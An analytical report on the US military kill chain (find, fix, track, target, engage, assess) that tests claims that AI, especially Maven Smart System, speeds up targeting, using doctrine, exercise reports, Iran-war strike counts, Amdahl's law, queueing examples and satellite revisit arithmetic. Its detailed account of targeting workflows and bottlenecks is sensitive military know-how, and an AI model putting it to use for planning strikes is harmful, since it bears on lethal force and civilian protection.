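# Which steps of the military kill chain AI speeds up, and which it does not

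## The steps from detection to strike, and who does the work at each

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. US doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Armed forces now say that artificial intelligence has cut the time between spotting a target and striking it from hours to minutes, or even seconds. Such claims are hard to judge from outside because the steps involve very different kinds of work. A satellite has to pass overhead, an analyst has to interpret an unclear image, a lawyer may ask about the risk to nearby buildings, and a weapon has to fly to the target. Software that speeds up one of these tasks may not speed up the others.

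The six steps are standard across the US armed forces and are listed in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* has more on who does the work inside an air operations center, the headquarters that runs an air campaign. The list is still in use. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, includes an hour's lesson on it, along with separate lessons on the law of war, intelligence collection and collateral damage estimation. The services keep the detailed procedures in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution, so outsiders have to reason from the general doctrine.

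### Find, fix, track

Take a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. It leaves its shed at night, drives to a firing point and will be gone within the hour. (The launcher is made up. The steps and duties come from doctrine, though job titles differ from one headquarters to the next.)

A sensor can find a target only if it is already looking in roughly the right place. In the step called sensor tasking, a collection manager decides which satellite, drone or aircraft looks where, and then has to wait until it can. The collection manager works from a plan based on a study of the ground and the enemy's habits, and the U.S. Air Force tells commanders not to send sensors out without some idea of what they may collect. If a drone's radar picks up a long vehicle beside a wood, an image analyst has to interpret the raw picture and report that something of interest is there, a step called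 exploitation. Staff can then pass the vehicle on for immediate attention, hand it to the slower planning process, keep looking, or drop it.

To fix the launcher, they turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and have located it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. This may require pulling a drone off another job, which the operations staff can often decide themselves but sometimes the air commander must. Fixing the launcher also involves estimating how long it will stay where it can be hit, and everyone working on the later steps has to act within that time. The step ends with positive identification (PID), the reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target.

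Once the staff have fixed the launcher, somebody has to keep it in view while others deliberate. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tracking starts at the fix and continues through the later steps until the effect of the strike is known. A quick decision is of little use if the drone operators have already lost the launcher, for example because it drove into a tunnel. The staff then have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

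### What happens inside "target"

To "target" the launcher means to decide whether to attack it, with what, and on whose authority. The U.S. Air Force says this can be the longest of the six steps because staff have to satisfy so many requirements.

A targeting officer starts with validation, which means checking whether destroying this launcher would serve the commander's objectives and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set when forces may fire) permit it. The officer also checks whether the launcher is on a list of targets that forces may not strike, or may strike only under certain conditions. The next step is weapon matching. The officer looks at which aircraft are near, their fuel and weapons, the weather, and the air defenses in the way, then works out which weapon would do the job and where it should land. Other staff clear the airspace and check that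 no friendly troops are nearby. Someone also books a sensor to observe the result.

Among these jobs sit the checks that protect civilians and keep the strike lawful. The six-word list shows none of them.

| Check | Who does it | What they have to settle | Where US doctrine puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Image analyst and other intelligence staff | Is this really a launcher? | Fix |
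| Collateral damage estimation (CDE) | Collateral damage analyst | What would this weapon, used here, probably do to civilians and their property? | Target |
| Legal review | Judge advocate (a military lawyer) | Would the proposed strike be lawful? | Target |
| Approval | The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the power | Do we strike? | Target |

Joint doctrine treats identification as a product of "fix" rather than grouping it with the other safeguards, so the launcher already counts as identified when the targeting officer starts work on it. U.S. Air Force guidance for military lawyers still has the judge advocate consider the factors that affect positive identification of a target of this kind, and staff confirm once more before the attack that the target is hostile. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision.

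Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is a set procedure with its own training. The Joint Targeting School manages that training and certifies courses run by others, including partner countries, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service.

The checks depend on one another. In planned targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a separate estimate of civilian harm for each type of weapon under consideration. If the same holds for the launcher, and the nearest aircraft turns out to carry a bigger bomb than the analyst assumed, the analyst has to redo the estimate and the lawyer and the commander have to review it. The U.S. Air Force encourages staff to start these jobs while others are still fixing and tracking the target, which shortens the whole chain without making any single job faster.

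### Engage and assess

Once the commander approves, headquarters sends the order to the crew of the chosen aircraft, who must receive and understand it. If the launcher was not in their orders before takeoff, they may also need clearance from a controller outside the headquarters, on a radar aircraft or with troops on the ground. The crew must then fly to the launcher.

After the strike, analysts assess what the weapon hit and whether the target needs to be hit again. This is called battle damage assessment (BDA). The first assessment confirms the impact and roughly estimates the damage. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, staff generally do not recommend another attack based on the first assessment alone, though a confirmed miss is an exception.

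The order of the steps can vary a good deal. If an armed drone itself spots the launcher, its crew may find and fix it almost at once, go through a much shorter approval process, fire, and watch the result through the same camera. Doctrine already provides for this sequence, which needs no AI.

### Why a planned target looks fast

The launcher is a dynamic target, meaning that people found it too late for the planned schedule and handle it as it appears. Staff develop, review and schedule a deliberate target before the operation that strikes it. Both kinds of target need essentially the same work, but people have to do all of it before the launcher drives away, whereas they do most of the work on a deliberate target before the day of the strike. Air headquarters schedule missions in an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours. Staff spend the preceding 72 to 96 hours building it,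 so about five orders are usually in progress at once, and regional commands keep files on possible targets long before any war. By the morning of the strike, a bridge on the schedule already has a folder, aimpoints, a choice of weapon, an estimate of civilian harm where one was needed, and the commander's approval. The crew normally have the authority to attack it by then, so the remaining work is to confirm that the earlier decisions still stand. Timing the strike from that morning would make it look very quick and leave out at least three days of work.

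According to the U.S. Air Force, staff who hurry give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and they may divert an aircraft whose bombs are poorly suited to the job. Both raise the risk that the strike will fail or harm civilians.

According to the U.S. Air Force, whether a target moves does not determine whether it is deliberate or dynamic. Planners who expect launchers in a certain valley can schedule an on-call mission, with aircraft ready and much of the thinking done in advance. A strike on a moving launcher can therefore be fast because of a plan written three days earlier, though an observer who saw only the last ten minutes might attribute the speed to software.

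### Four kinds of software that people call AI

Many American claims about speed concern Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon founded that project in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, has been the main industry partner since. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the present system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises that end with live fire at practice targets. Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends while a person decides. It contains four kinds of program.

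Computer vision detects objects in images. On a Maven user's screen, a yellow box marks a possible target in satellite or drone footage, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. Some of the models that draw the boxes belong to other parts of Project Maven and feed their results into the system. This kind of software supports the find step and can help with fix and track. Its performance depends on conditions. Soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and that they had to go back to the developers to improve it. A yellow box also falls well short of positive identification (PID), because people still have to establish that an object that looks like a launcher is one.

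A second kind of program matches weapons to targets. The user picks a detected object, and Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This helps with one part of the "target" step. Sorting aircraft by distance needs no machine learning, so readers can infer little about how such a program works from the label "AI".

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarize and draft text. In Maven they answer questions in plain English, work through documents that users upload and suggest courses of action. A former technology chief of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, says they can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Anthropic's model Claude has supplied these functions. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that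 barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. When CSIS wrote about this in the first half of that year, outsiders did not know which model would replace Claude.

The last kind is workflow software, which moves files between people and may well save the most time. Maven puts sensor feeds, maps and the positions of friendly forces on one screen, carries a request up the chain of command for approval, passes it to the unit that will fire, and stores the damage assessment afterwards. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled doing this in "eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right." Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said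 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The figures are a founder's remark in an interview and shouldn't be treated as a measurement. If they are roughly right, a large part of the gain comes from putting everything in one place, which any competent database could do.

CSIS reports that Palantir's documentation lists six baseline capabilities for Maven, from "battlespace management" to "generative AI". The list does not include collateral damage estimation or legal review by name, though it is not presented as complete, and "target management" could include either. Maven can send a request to an approver, but that is not evidence that it has reduced the time the approver spends thinking.

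By the first half of 2026, Maven's users included the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run US operations, other parts of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and NATO allies. The number of users is uncertain. Reports put it above 20,000 in May 2025, and Palantir says it doubles every six months. CSIS infers from this that it has reached roughly 80,000. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, an approved purchase with a lasting place in the budget.

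The claims that accompany this growth are large, but none of them shows which steps became faster. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That figure is a count of targets, and many of those struck on the opening day were presumably deliberate ones with days of work behind them. Probasco reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000, but that result concerns staff numbers. Only an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes a claim about speed, saying that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. The official does not say which steps were timed.

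## How to time a kill chain and read a claim about its speed

"Ten times faster" could mean that an analyst reads a satellite image in six seconds instead of a minute, or that a headquarters takes two hours instead of twenty to go from first sighting a target to striking it. To judge such a claim, a reader has to find out when the clock started and stopped.

For the missile launcher, the clock might start when staff ask for a drone, when the drone's radar picks up a long vehicle, or when an analyst reports it. It might stop when software proposes an aircraft, when the commander approves, or when the bomb lands. Timing only from the image to the order leaves out the wait for a sensor and the aircraft's flight. An engineer who writes software for reading images has good reason to time only that step, but anyone who repeats the result as if it covered the whole chain understates how long the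 chain takes.

An average time also depends on which targets are counted. If a headquarters times only completed strikes, it leaves out every launcher that drove away before approval, and the average makes the staff's performance look better than it was. The best run of a demonstration is likewise a poor guide to a typical run.

People also use "speed" for three different quantities. Latency is the time one target takes to pass through a step or the whole chain. Throughput is the number of targets that pass through in a given time. Labor is the number of people the work takes. Little's law, from queueing theory, says that throughput equals the number of targets in progress divided by latency. If each target takes three days and staff always have 3,000 in progress, they finish 1,000 a day. With twice the staff and twice as many targets in progress, they would finish 2,000 a day, but each target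 would still take three days, which is too slow to hit a launcher that will be gone within the hour.

### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

In September 2020 the US Army held a live-fire demonstration, Project Convergence 2020, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona to show how AI, networks and guns might work together. Officials claimed to have cut the time "from sensor to shooter" from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to the defense technology outlet C4ISRNET (2020).

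In one test, satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. A program called Prometheus combined the data and picked out targets, which appeared on the operators' digital map. Another program, FIRESTORM, recommended a long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons and their distance from the target. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away.

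This claim is about latency, measured from when a sensor collected the data to when somebody ordered a weapon to engage. It leaves out the wait for the satellite, the shell's flight and the damage check. The flight alone took longer than all the steps from identifying the target to sending the order. If the shell averaged 500 meters a second (an assumed figure), it was in the air for 80 seconds. Including the flight, the total falls from 1,280 seconds to 100, which is about 13 times faster, compared with 60 times by the Army's measure.

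Officials and reporters gave different accounts of what the 20 seconds covered. Before the demonstration, General Mike Murray, who ran Army Futures Command, spoke of "less than 20 seconds" from when a satellite or drone detects a target to when the artillery opens fire, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. Roque (2020), who watched the event for the defense publisher Janes, described the goal as a shorter "decision-making cycle". C4ISRNET reported that the time depended on network quality and the number of hops the data had to make. It did not report how the Army arrived at the original figure of 20 minutes, or how many runs took less than 20 seconds.

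The demonstration had many problems. Murray said the Army was having "some success" with "very immature technologies", and that people at Yuma were recoding software every night. Roque saw multiple misfires over several hours and heard questions about whether the network was a single point of failure, though the 20-second goal was "seemingly achieved". Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found.

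Even so, the test is decent evidence that software can pass on a target and propose a weapon within seconds when the sensors, links and guns are all in place. Part of the time saved came from FIRESTORM checking that two weapons would not fire at the same target, which operators normally did by telephone. The test is much weaker evidence about the steps that protect civilians. A person approved each shot, but the targets were staged on a proving ground, so nobody had to work out whether civilians were nearby. Murray also expected a real enemy to jam the links and leave the Army with much less bandwidth.

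### Twenty people and two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps' result with Maven, 20 people doing the work of 2,000, is a claim about labor. If it is right, the saving is very large, and an army could use it in several ways. It could cut most of the staff, give people more time to check each target, or set up a hundred cells of 20 and handle far more targets, provided it had enough sensors, approvers and weapons to keep them all busy. The staff numbers don't show that an army would do any of these, or that a single target takes less time.

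The ratio of a hundred to one calls for caution. Probasco drew on interviews and a visit to a development exercise in June 2023, and does not define "performance", so a reader can't tell whether the two cells handled the same number of targets, took the same time over each, or made equally few mistakes. One cell handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while the other shot at practice targets. The head counts may also cover different jobs. At least 21 software and AI companies helped build the system, and their engineers are presumably not among the 20. Drones, satellites and networks also improved in the two decades between the two cells, so some of the saving would have come without AI.

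Officials repeat the comparison alongside other kinds of claims. In a 2025 conference speech, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave the labor figure, saying that the 20 had matched "and even" exceeded the 2,000, as reported in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). He also gave a latency figure, saying that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes during an exercise. Finally, he mentioned a throughput target, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which includes decisions to dismiss a target and would leave a lone approver under four seconds for each. The latency figure is the most useful for judging the kill chain because it has a stated start and end, though it comes from one cell in one exercise, and "hours" and "minutes" are imprecise.

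### A thousand targets in a day

The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is a throughput of about 42 targets an hour, which would be the same whether staff had spent ten minutes or ten months on each target.

For many of these targets, the true figure is closer to ten months. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the total at a press briefing two days later. The Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, quotes him as saying the operation resulted from "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning and refinement" against this set of targets. He said that about 57 hours into the war, US forces had neutralized "hundreds of pre-planned targets". He did not say how many of the first 1,000 were among them.

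A rough guess from later statements is that most of the first day's thousand targets were on a schedule before the first aircraft took off. Over 38 days US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, of which 4,000, or about 31 percent, were dynamic, according to Caine's figures, published by Joint Base San Antonio. The dynamic share was probably lower at the start, since Caine said on March 31 that growing control of the air was letting his forces switch toward more dynamic targets, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). The other 9,000 or so, which were not dynamic, were not necessarily ready before the war, because staff could have developed many of them over days while it was going on.

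At the March briefing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described a dynamic strike as one in which the pilot receives a new target during the flight. This differs a little from the doctrinal meaning, which depends on the planned schedule. A crew could receive a target in the air that analysts had studied for weeks, so even a count of 4,000 dynamic strikes doesn't show that forces found and bombed that many targets within minutes. According to Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*, Caine said that forces "immediately addressed" these targets, but he did not say how long that took. Hegseth reported 200 dynamic strikes in a single night near the end of March. That number is better evidence of work at short notice than the opening day's 1,000, though it too measures throughput.

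The daily pace is also informative. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, published running totals. Phillips (2026) reported the total for the first 72 hours. Later totals are in three CENTCOM fact sheets from 2026: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, which covers the period to April 6.

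| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | more than 1,700 | 350 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 220 |

The averages are rough because most of the totals are minimums, but the pace fell by more than half after the first day and never recovered. This could be because the force started the war with a large stock of finished targets and then had to produce new ones. It could also be because crews got tired, missiles ran low or Iran had fewer things left to hit, so we can't tell from the table how much the software contributed.

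Comparisons with earlier wars don't settle it either. CSIS called the first day's total ten times what had been possible before. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS and Cooper may be using different baselines, but by Cooper's comparison, the United States managed about half as much in 2003, 14 years before Project Maven existed.

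A CENTCOM spokesman told Manson that AI supported the initial screening of incoming data and freed analysts for verification and harder analysis. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson added that the language models were speeding up the processes around a decision, not finding targets in images. She also thought that some of the targets may have been dynamic. These accounts are compatible with AI saving a lot of time in exploitation, but they don't give the time from detection to strike.

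Two other claims from the same war are about latency. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports Cooper's remark that AI had turned processes of hours or days into seconds. Nobody can check this without knowing which processes he meant. The article also reports a much more precise claim from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, that threat intelligence used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now takes two or three seconds. That is several hundred times faster, but the figure covers only the sending of warnings to aircrews, not the approval of strikes.

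Even a simple count of targets needs care. On March 13 Hegseth said more than 15,000 enemy targets had been hit, but he was speaking of both American and Israeli strikes (Associated Press, *Hegseth says more than 15,000 enemy targets have been hit*, 2026). CENTCOM's own total for the first 13 days was about 6,000, so the larger number presumably includes Israel's. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the count at 13,000 after one month, about a week before CENTCOM reported that total. The war was still going on in November, and O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

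### How much one faster step can save

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than that part's share of the total time. He was thinking of computers with many processors, but the same arithmetic applies to a headquarters.

Call the original time for the whole chain 1. Software speeds up a share p of it by a factor of s. The untouched work still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated work now takes p/s. The whole chain is therefore faster by

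gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The gain can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If the steps that software speeds up originally took half of the chain's total time, the chain can become at most twice as fast, even if those steps become instant.

Here is an invented example, in minutes. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real headquarters.

| Step | Before | After |
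|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a sensor | 30 | 30 |
| Exploitation | 30 | 1 |
| Positive identification | 15 | 15 |
| Passing data and matching a weapon | 15 | 1 |
| Collateral damage estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Legal review and approval | 10 | 10 |
| Flight to the target | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 77 |

The two accelerated steps took 45 of the original 120 minutes, so p is 0.375. They now take 2 minutes, so s is 22.5. The formula gives a gain of 1.56, and the ceiling is 1.6. Software a thousand times faster would save less than two more minutes.

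Several different claims about the speed of this chain can be truthful, depending on which steps are timed. A company that times only its own two steps can report that they are 22.5 times faster. An officer who times the chain from the image's arrival until staff have matched a weapon gets 60 minutes before and 17 after, which is 3.5 times faster. If the officer keeps timing until the commander approves, 80 minutes become 37, which is 2.2 times faster. The launcher's crew care about the whole chain, which is 43 minutes shorter, down from 120 minutes to 77.

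The human checks, which are identification, the collateral damage estimate, and legal review and approval, still take 35 minutes. Their share of the total has risen from 29 to 45 percent because the other steps now take less time, and an impatient commander may conclude from this that lawyers and analysts have become the problem. In this example, abolishing legal review and approval would save 10 minutes, while having a sensor overhead in advance would save up to 30.

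The answer changes if an armed drone is already watching the launcher. There is then no wait for a sensor and almost no flight time, so the chain takes about 37 minutes, 35 of which are human checks. Human checks can therefore be the binding constraint on a drone strike but not on a strike that begins with a request for a satellite, even with the same software and lawyers. Anyone who claims that human checks are the binding constraint should say which kind of strike they mean.

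The formula assumes that the steps run one after another, but good staffs overlap them. If an analyst can do the 10-minute collateral damage estimate during the 15 minutes of identification, the chain gets 10 minutes shorter without new software, and speeding up the estimate would not shorten it further. The formula also assumes that speeding up one step doesn't change how long the others take. Clearer detections could make identification easier, and many false ones would make it harder.

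### When nominations outrun the reviewers

The example covered a single target. With many targets, people also have to wait for each other, and this waiting can take much longer than the work itself.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a headquarters has ten reviewers who each need 10 minutes per nomination, so together they clear 60 an hour. Analysts used to send them 50 an hour, but new software raises this to 100. After one hour, 40 nominations are waiting, and after six hours, 240 are. If the reviewers take nominations in order, one that arrives at the six-hour mark will wait four hours.

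Each review still takes 10 minutes, but the target that took 77 minutes in the example above now takes 317, longer than the 120 it took before the software was introduced. A launcher that will leave within an hour can't be struck in time if its file arrives more than 90 minutes into the shift. Approved strikes can rise from 50 an hour to at most 60, even though nominations have doubled.

In practice, nominations come in bunches, so a backlog can form even when the average number per hour is slightly below what the reviewers can handle. Some targets stop mattering while they wait, and staff can remove those from the queue.

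The headquarters can bring in seven more reviewers, put fleeting targets first, or set a higher bar for what analysts send forward. It can also tell reviewers to spend six minutes on each case, which is quicker to arrange but riskier. Review may not be the real limit, though. If the aircraft can strike only 40 targets an hour, clearing 100 files an hour just moves the backlog from the lawyers to the operations floor. The step with the lowest capacity limits throughput, and it need not be the step that takes the most minutes.

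### Putting a time on every step

Applying any of this to a real force requires a time for each step, which very little public work provides. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, shows what such a study can do and how little data is available for it.

Their kill chain is defensive. The target is an incoming missile or drone, and its flight time sets the deadline. The team divided the usual six steps into 17 smaller ones. They could not find public figures for how long people take on each step, so they worked backward from the deadline. A Chinese WZ-8 drone detected by an early-warning radar would leave 58.65 minutes, and they assumed that people working without AI would need all of that time, or 3.45 minutes a step if divided equally. A DF-17 hypersonic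 missile detected by a ship's radar would leave 1.51 minutes, or 0.09 minutes (about five seconds) a step, which they took as the pace of full automation.

The case in between is a DF-21D missile, which leaves the defense 9.72 minutes. The team gave each step as much automation as seemed safe. For example, data collection could be fully automatic, while a person would choose among the machine's suggestions for how to attack. In 1,000 simulated engagements, the defense failed every time, with the missile landing while the attack options were still under consideration. When the team increased the automation of six of the steps, including the choice of attack and the attack itself, the defense succeeded in every run.

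This result depends heavily on times that the team assumed, so it does not prove that cautious human control loses battles. The team treated every detection and interception as certain to succeed, and applied one curve for the time saved by automation to all 17 steps. Their analysis also found that the "observe" stage had the strongest effect on total time. That finding was almost inevitable, because the stage contains seven of the 17 steps and every step had the same allowance. Jones and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data and recommend collecting real times.

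The model does establish the narrower point that when an attacker sets a deadline of a few minutes, small delays add up and there may be no spare time to absorb them. A planned strike on a bridge has no such deadline, so a result from missile defense is a poor argument for hurrying it.

Armed forces could collect the missing times fairly easily. Software that passes a file between desks can record when the file arrives, when somebody opens it and when it leaves, which would separate waiting from work. A legislator or inspector could ask for separate records for dynamic and deliberate targets, including targets that staff rejected or lost. They could also ask for records of the same steps from before the armed forces adopted the software.

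## Finding the target: waiting for a sensor and reading what it collects

An official who says that AI has sped up "detection" could mean sensor tasking, exploitation or both. In the invented example above, each took 30 minutes. Computer vision can make exploitation much faster, but sensor tasking is mostly waiting for other people, for satellites and aircraft, and for data to travel.

### Getting to the front of the line

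Suppose an analyst gets a tip that the missile launcher will drive to a firing point behind a wood tonight. If no drone is near, somebody has to request a satellite image. In tests during two exercises in 2024, new software cut the time needed to create a request from 60 minutes to five, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. The only cause he gives for the saving is a simpler user interface.

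The request then competes with everyone else's. The government has a limited number of satellites, and the intelligence agencies that control them have the President as their main customer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Europe to Pacific, Space Commanders Want More Commercial Data* reports that military commanders have complained that the data they need come too slowly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sorts many of the requests. *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), by the agency's deputy director, describes a center where NGA staff sit beside Space Force personnel and weigh requests against national priorities. A program could rank the requests in seconds, but if several need the same satellite at the same time, giving the launcher higher priority still lowers the priority of another request.

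A low-priority request can wait a long time. Joe Morrison, an executive at a satellite company, told Defense One (2024) that analysts in a relatively quiet part of the world could wait weeks just to hear back. He had a reason to mention bad cases, because his industry wanted more money for a rival Space Force program. A wartime request to find a launcher would also rank far higher than those analysts' requests.

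That rival program buys analysis from commercial companies, mostly for things like wildfires and humanitarian crises. It is a well-documented case of how purchasing rules can cause delays, though it isn't part of a kill chain. *National Security Space* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the program should deliver urgent products in under 72 hours. In 2024 military lawyers objected to the way the Space Force was paying for them. Officials expected that under the new purchasing rules, buying even an urgent product could take four to six weeks. In December 2025, contracting officials approved three price categories in advance, which seems to have removed most of the delay.

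Customers can also lose access to commercial satellites. One American imaging company told GAO that in February 2026 it temporarily stopped customers from ordering pictures of the Middle East in order to protect US military interests. The restriction presumably applied only to customers other than the US military, but an ally that relied on those satellites would have had to wait, however good its software was.

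### Waiting for something to pass overhead

Once the request is approved, a satellite has to come within view of the wood. Vantor, an American company that sells satellite images, has ten imaging satellites that can revisit the same place up to 15 times a day. If those 15 visits were evenly spaced, a satellite would pass every 96 minutes, and a request made at a random moment would wait 48 minutes on average.

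Even spacing is optimistic, because ordinary cameras need daylight. Suppose all 15 passes come during the day, 48 minutes apart, followed by nothing for the remaining 768 minutes. (The schedule is invented.) To get the average wait, square each gap, add up the squares and divide by twice the length of the day:

average wait = (14 × 48² + 768²) / (2 × 1,440) = 216 minutes

The number of passes is the same, but the average wait is now more than three and a half hours. Long gaps raise the average so much because a request is more likely to arrive during one, and then waits longer for the next pass.

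The launcher travels at night, so its hunters need a different sensor. Radar satellites can image the ground in the dark and in all weather, and Vantor sells images from a partner company's radar satellites alongside its own images. Planning software can work out which satellite will pass next and choose radar when the forecast is cloudy, but it can't make a satellite arrive any sooner.

More satellites would shorten the wait. Vantor plans to expand its fleet about fivefold and also add two dozen satellites that take less detailed pictures but pass over the same place more often, according to Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026). The complete fleet should be able to photograph any place on Earth every 15 minutes, which would cut the average wait to seven or eight minutes, but Vantor does not expect its two new types of satellite until 2027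 and 2029. In a May 2026 speech, Markham said that some people expect to know everything all the time and that this expectation is running ahead of reality, according to *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

The wait for an aircraft depends on how far away it is. Suppose a drone is 200 kilometers away and flies at 300 kilometers an hour. It would need 40 minutes to arrive. Software might find a closer drone, or suggest sending one to the valley before anyone sees a launcher.

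Waiting for a sensor is mainly a problem with dynamic targets. A bridge stays where it is, so an image from last week may be good enough for much of the planning. One NGA service alone delivered more than 325 million unclassified images to users in 2025, according to Markham. Times measured on deliberate targets are therefore very little help in estimating the wait for a sensor.

### Getting the picture to the ground

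After the satellite takes the picture, the data still have to reach somebody. Vantor's *Real-time Geospatial Intelligence* (2026) breaks this trip into four steps:

1. The satellite sends raw data to an antenna on the ground. If the operator has few antennas, it may take hours for the satellite to reach one.
2. A network carries the data to a central plant, which can take 15 to 30 minutes.
3. Computers at the plant turn the data into a picture, after the data have waited behind images from the rest of the fleet.
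4. The picture goes to a server, where the customer can collect it.

For customers without their own ground station, delivery of a satellite image typically takes 90 minutes or more. In early tests of a new system, Vantor cut this to between 11 and 15 minutes through ordinary engineering. Its engineers processed the data next to the antenna instead of sending it elsewhere first, reserved computers for urgent images so that they no longer waited in line, and rewrote the processing software. Moving the antenna 500 miles can also change the delivery time by more than 20 minutes.

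These figures come from a company with something to sell, but its customers are asking for this kind of speed. Industry executives said in SpaceNews' *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* that government buyers wanted images within 60 or 90 minutes two years ago and now ask for less than 20 or even 10. The same article describes a Vantor sales meeting in January 2026 at which a satellite photographed the venue. Thirteen minutes later, a buzzer signaled that the picture was ready. That is impressive for getting an image from orbit to screen, but the timing began when the satellite took the picture. The organizers already knew where to look and when the satellite would pass, so the demonstration left out requesting the image, ranking the request and waiting for the satellite.

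Results in the field have been slower. While American troops were leaving an air base in Niger in 2024, the Space Force used commercial satellites to watch the area around it. The time from collection to delivery to the security forces averaged about three and a half hours and was one and a half at best, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Commercial Space Services Kept US Troops Safe While Leaving Niger*. Measuring until the forces receive the product is more useful than measuring until it reaches a company's server.

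AI may help most with tasking when one sensor directs another, which is called cueing. Suppose a satellite photographs a long vehicle on the road at noon. If the image takes an hour to reach an analyst and somebody then has to write a new request, the next satellite may already have passed. Satellogic, another imaging company, is testing radio links that let one satellite instruct the one behind it to take more pictures, according to SpaceNews. In its test, the company delivered data within a couple of minutes of capture. It also plans to put detection software on new satellites due in 2027, so they can send down a short alert and a small piece of the image.

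Planet Labs has a similar plan for about 40 satellites, called Owl, and promises images analyzed by AI within an hour (Pashankar, 2025, *Planet Labs to Launch Satellites Promising Images in an Hour*). It scheduled a test launch for late 2026. Such cueing would save significant time in both tasking and exploitation, but only if a second satellite is close behind the first, which again depends on the number of satellites.

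### Drone video that nobody had time to watch

The US military had the opposite problem with drones. By 2017 it was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Manson described to Bateman a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. A faster drone would not have helped, because the delay was in exploitation, the step in which analysts interpret what a sensor collects.

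Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel behind Project Maven, thought computer vision could do some of the watching. One of his colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*). The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017.

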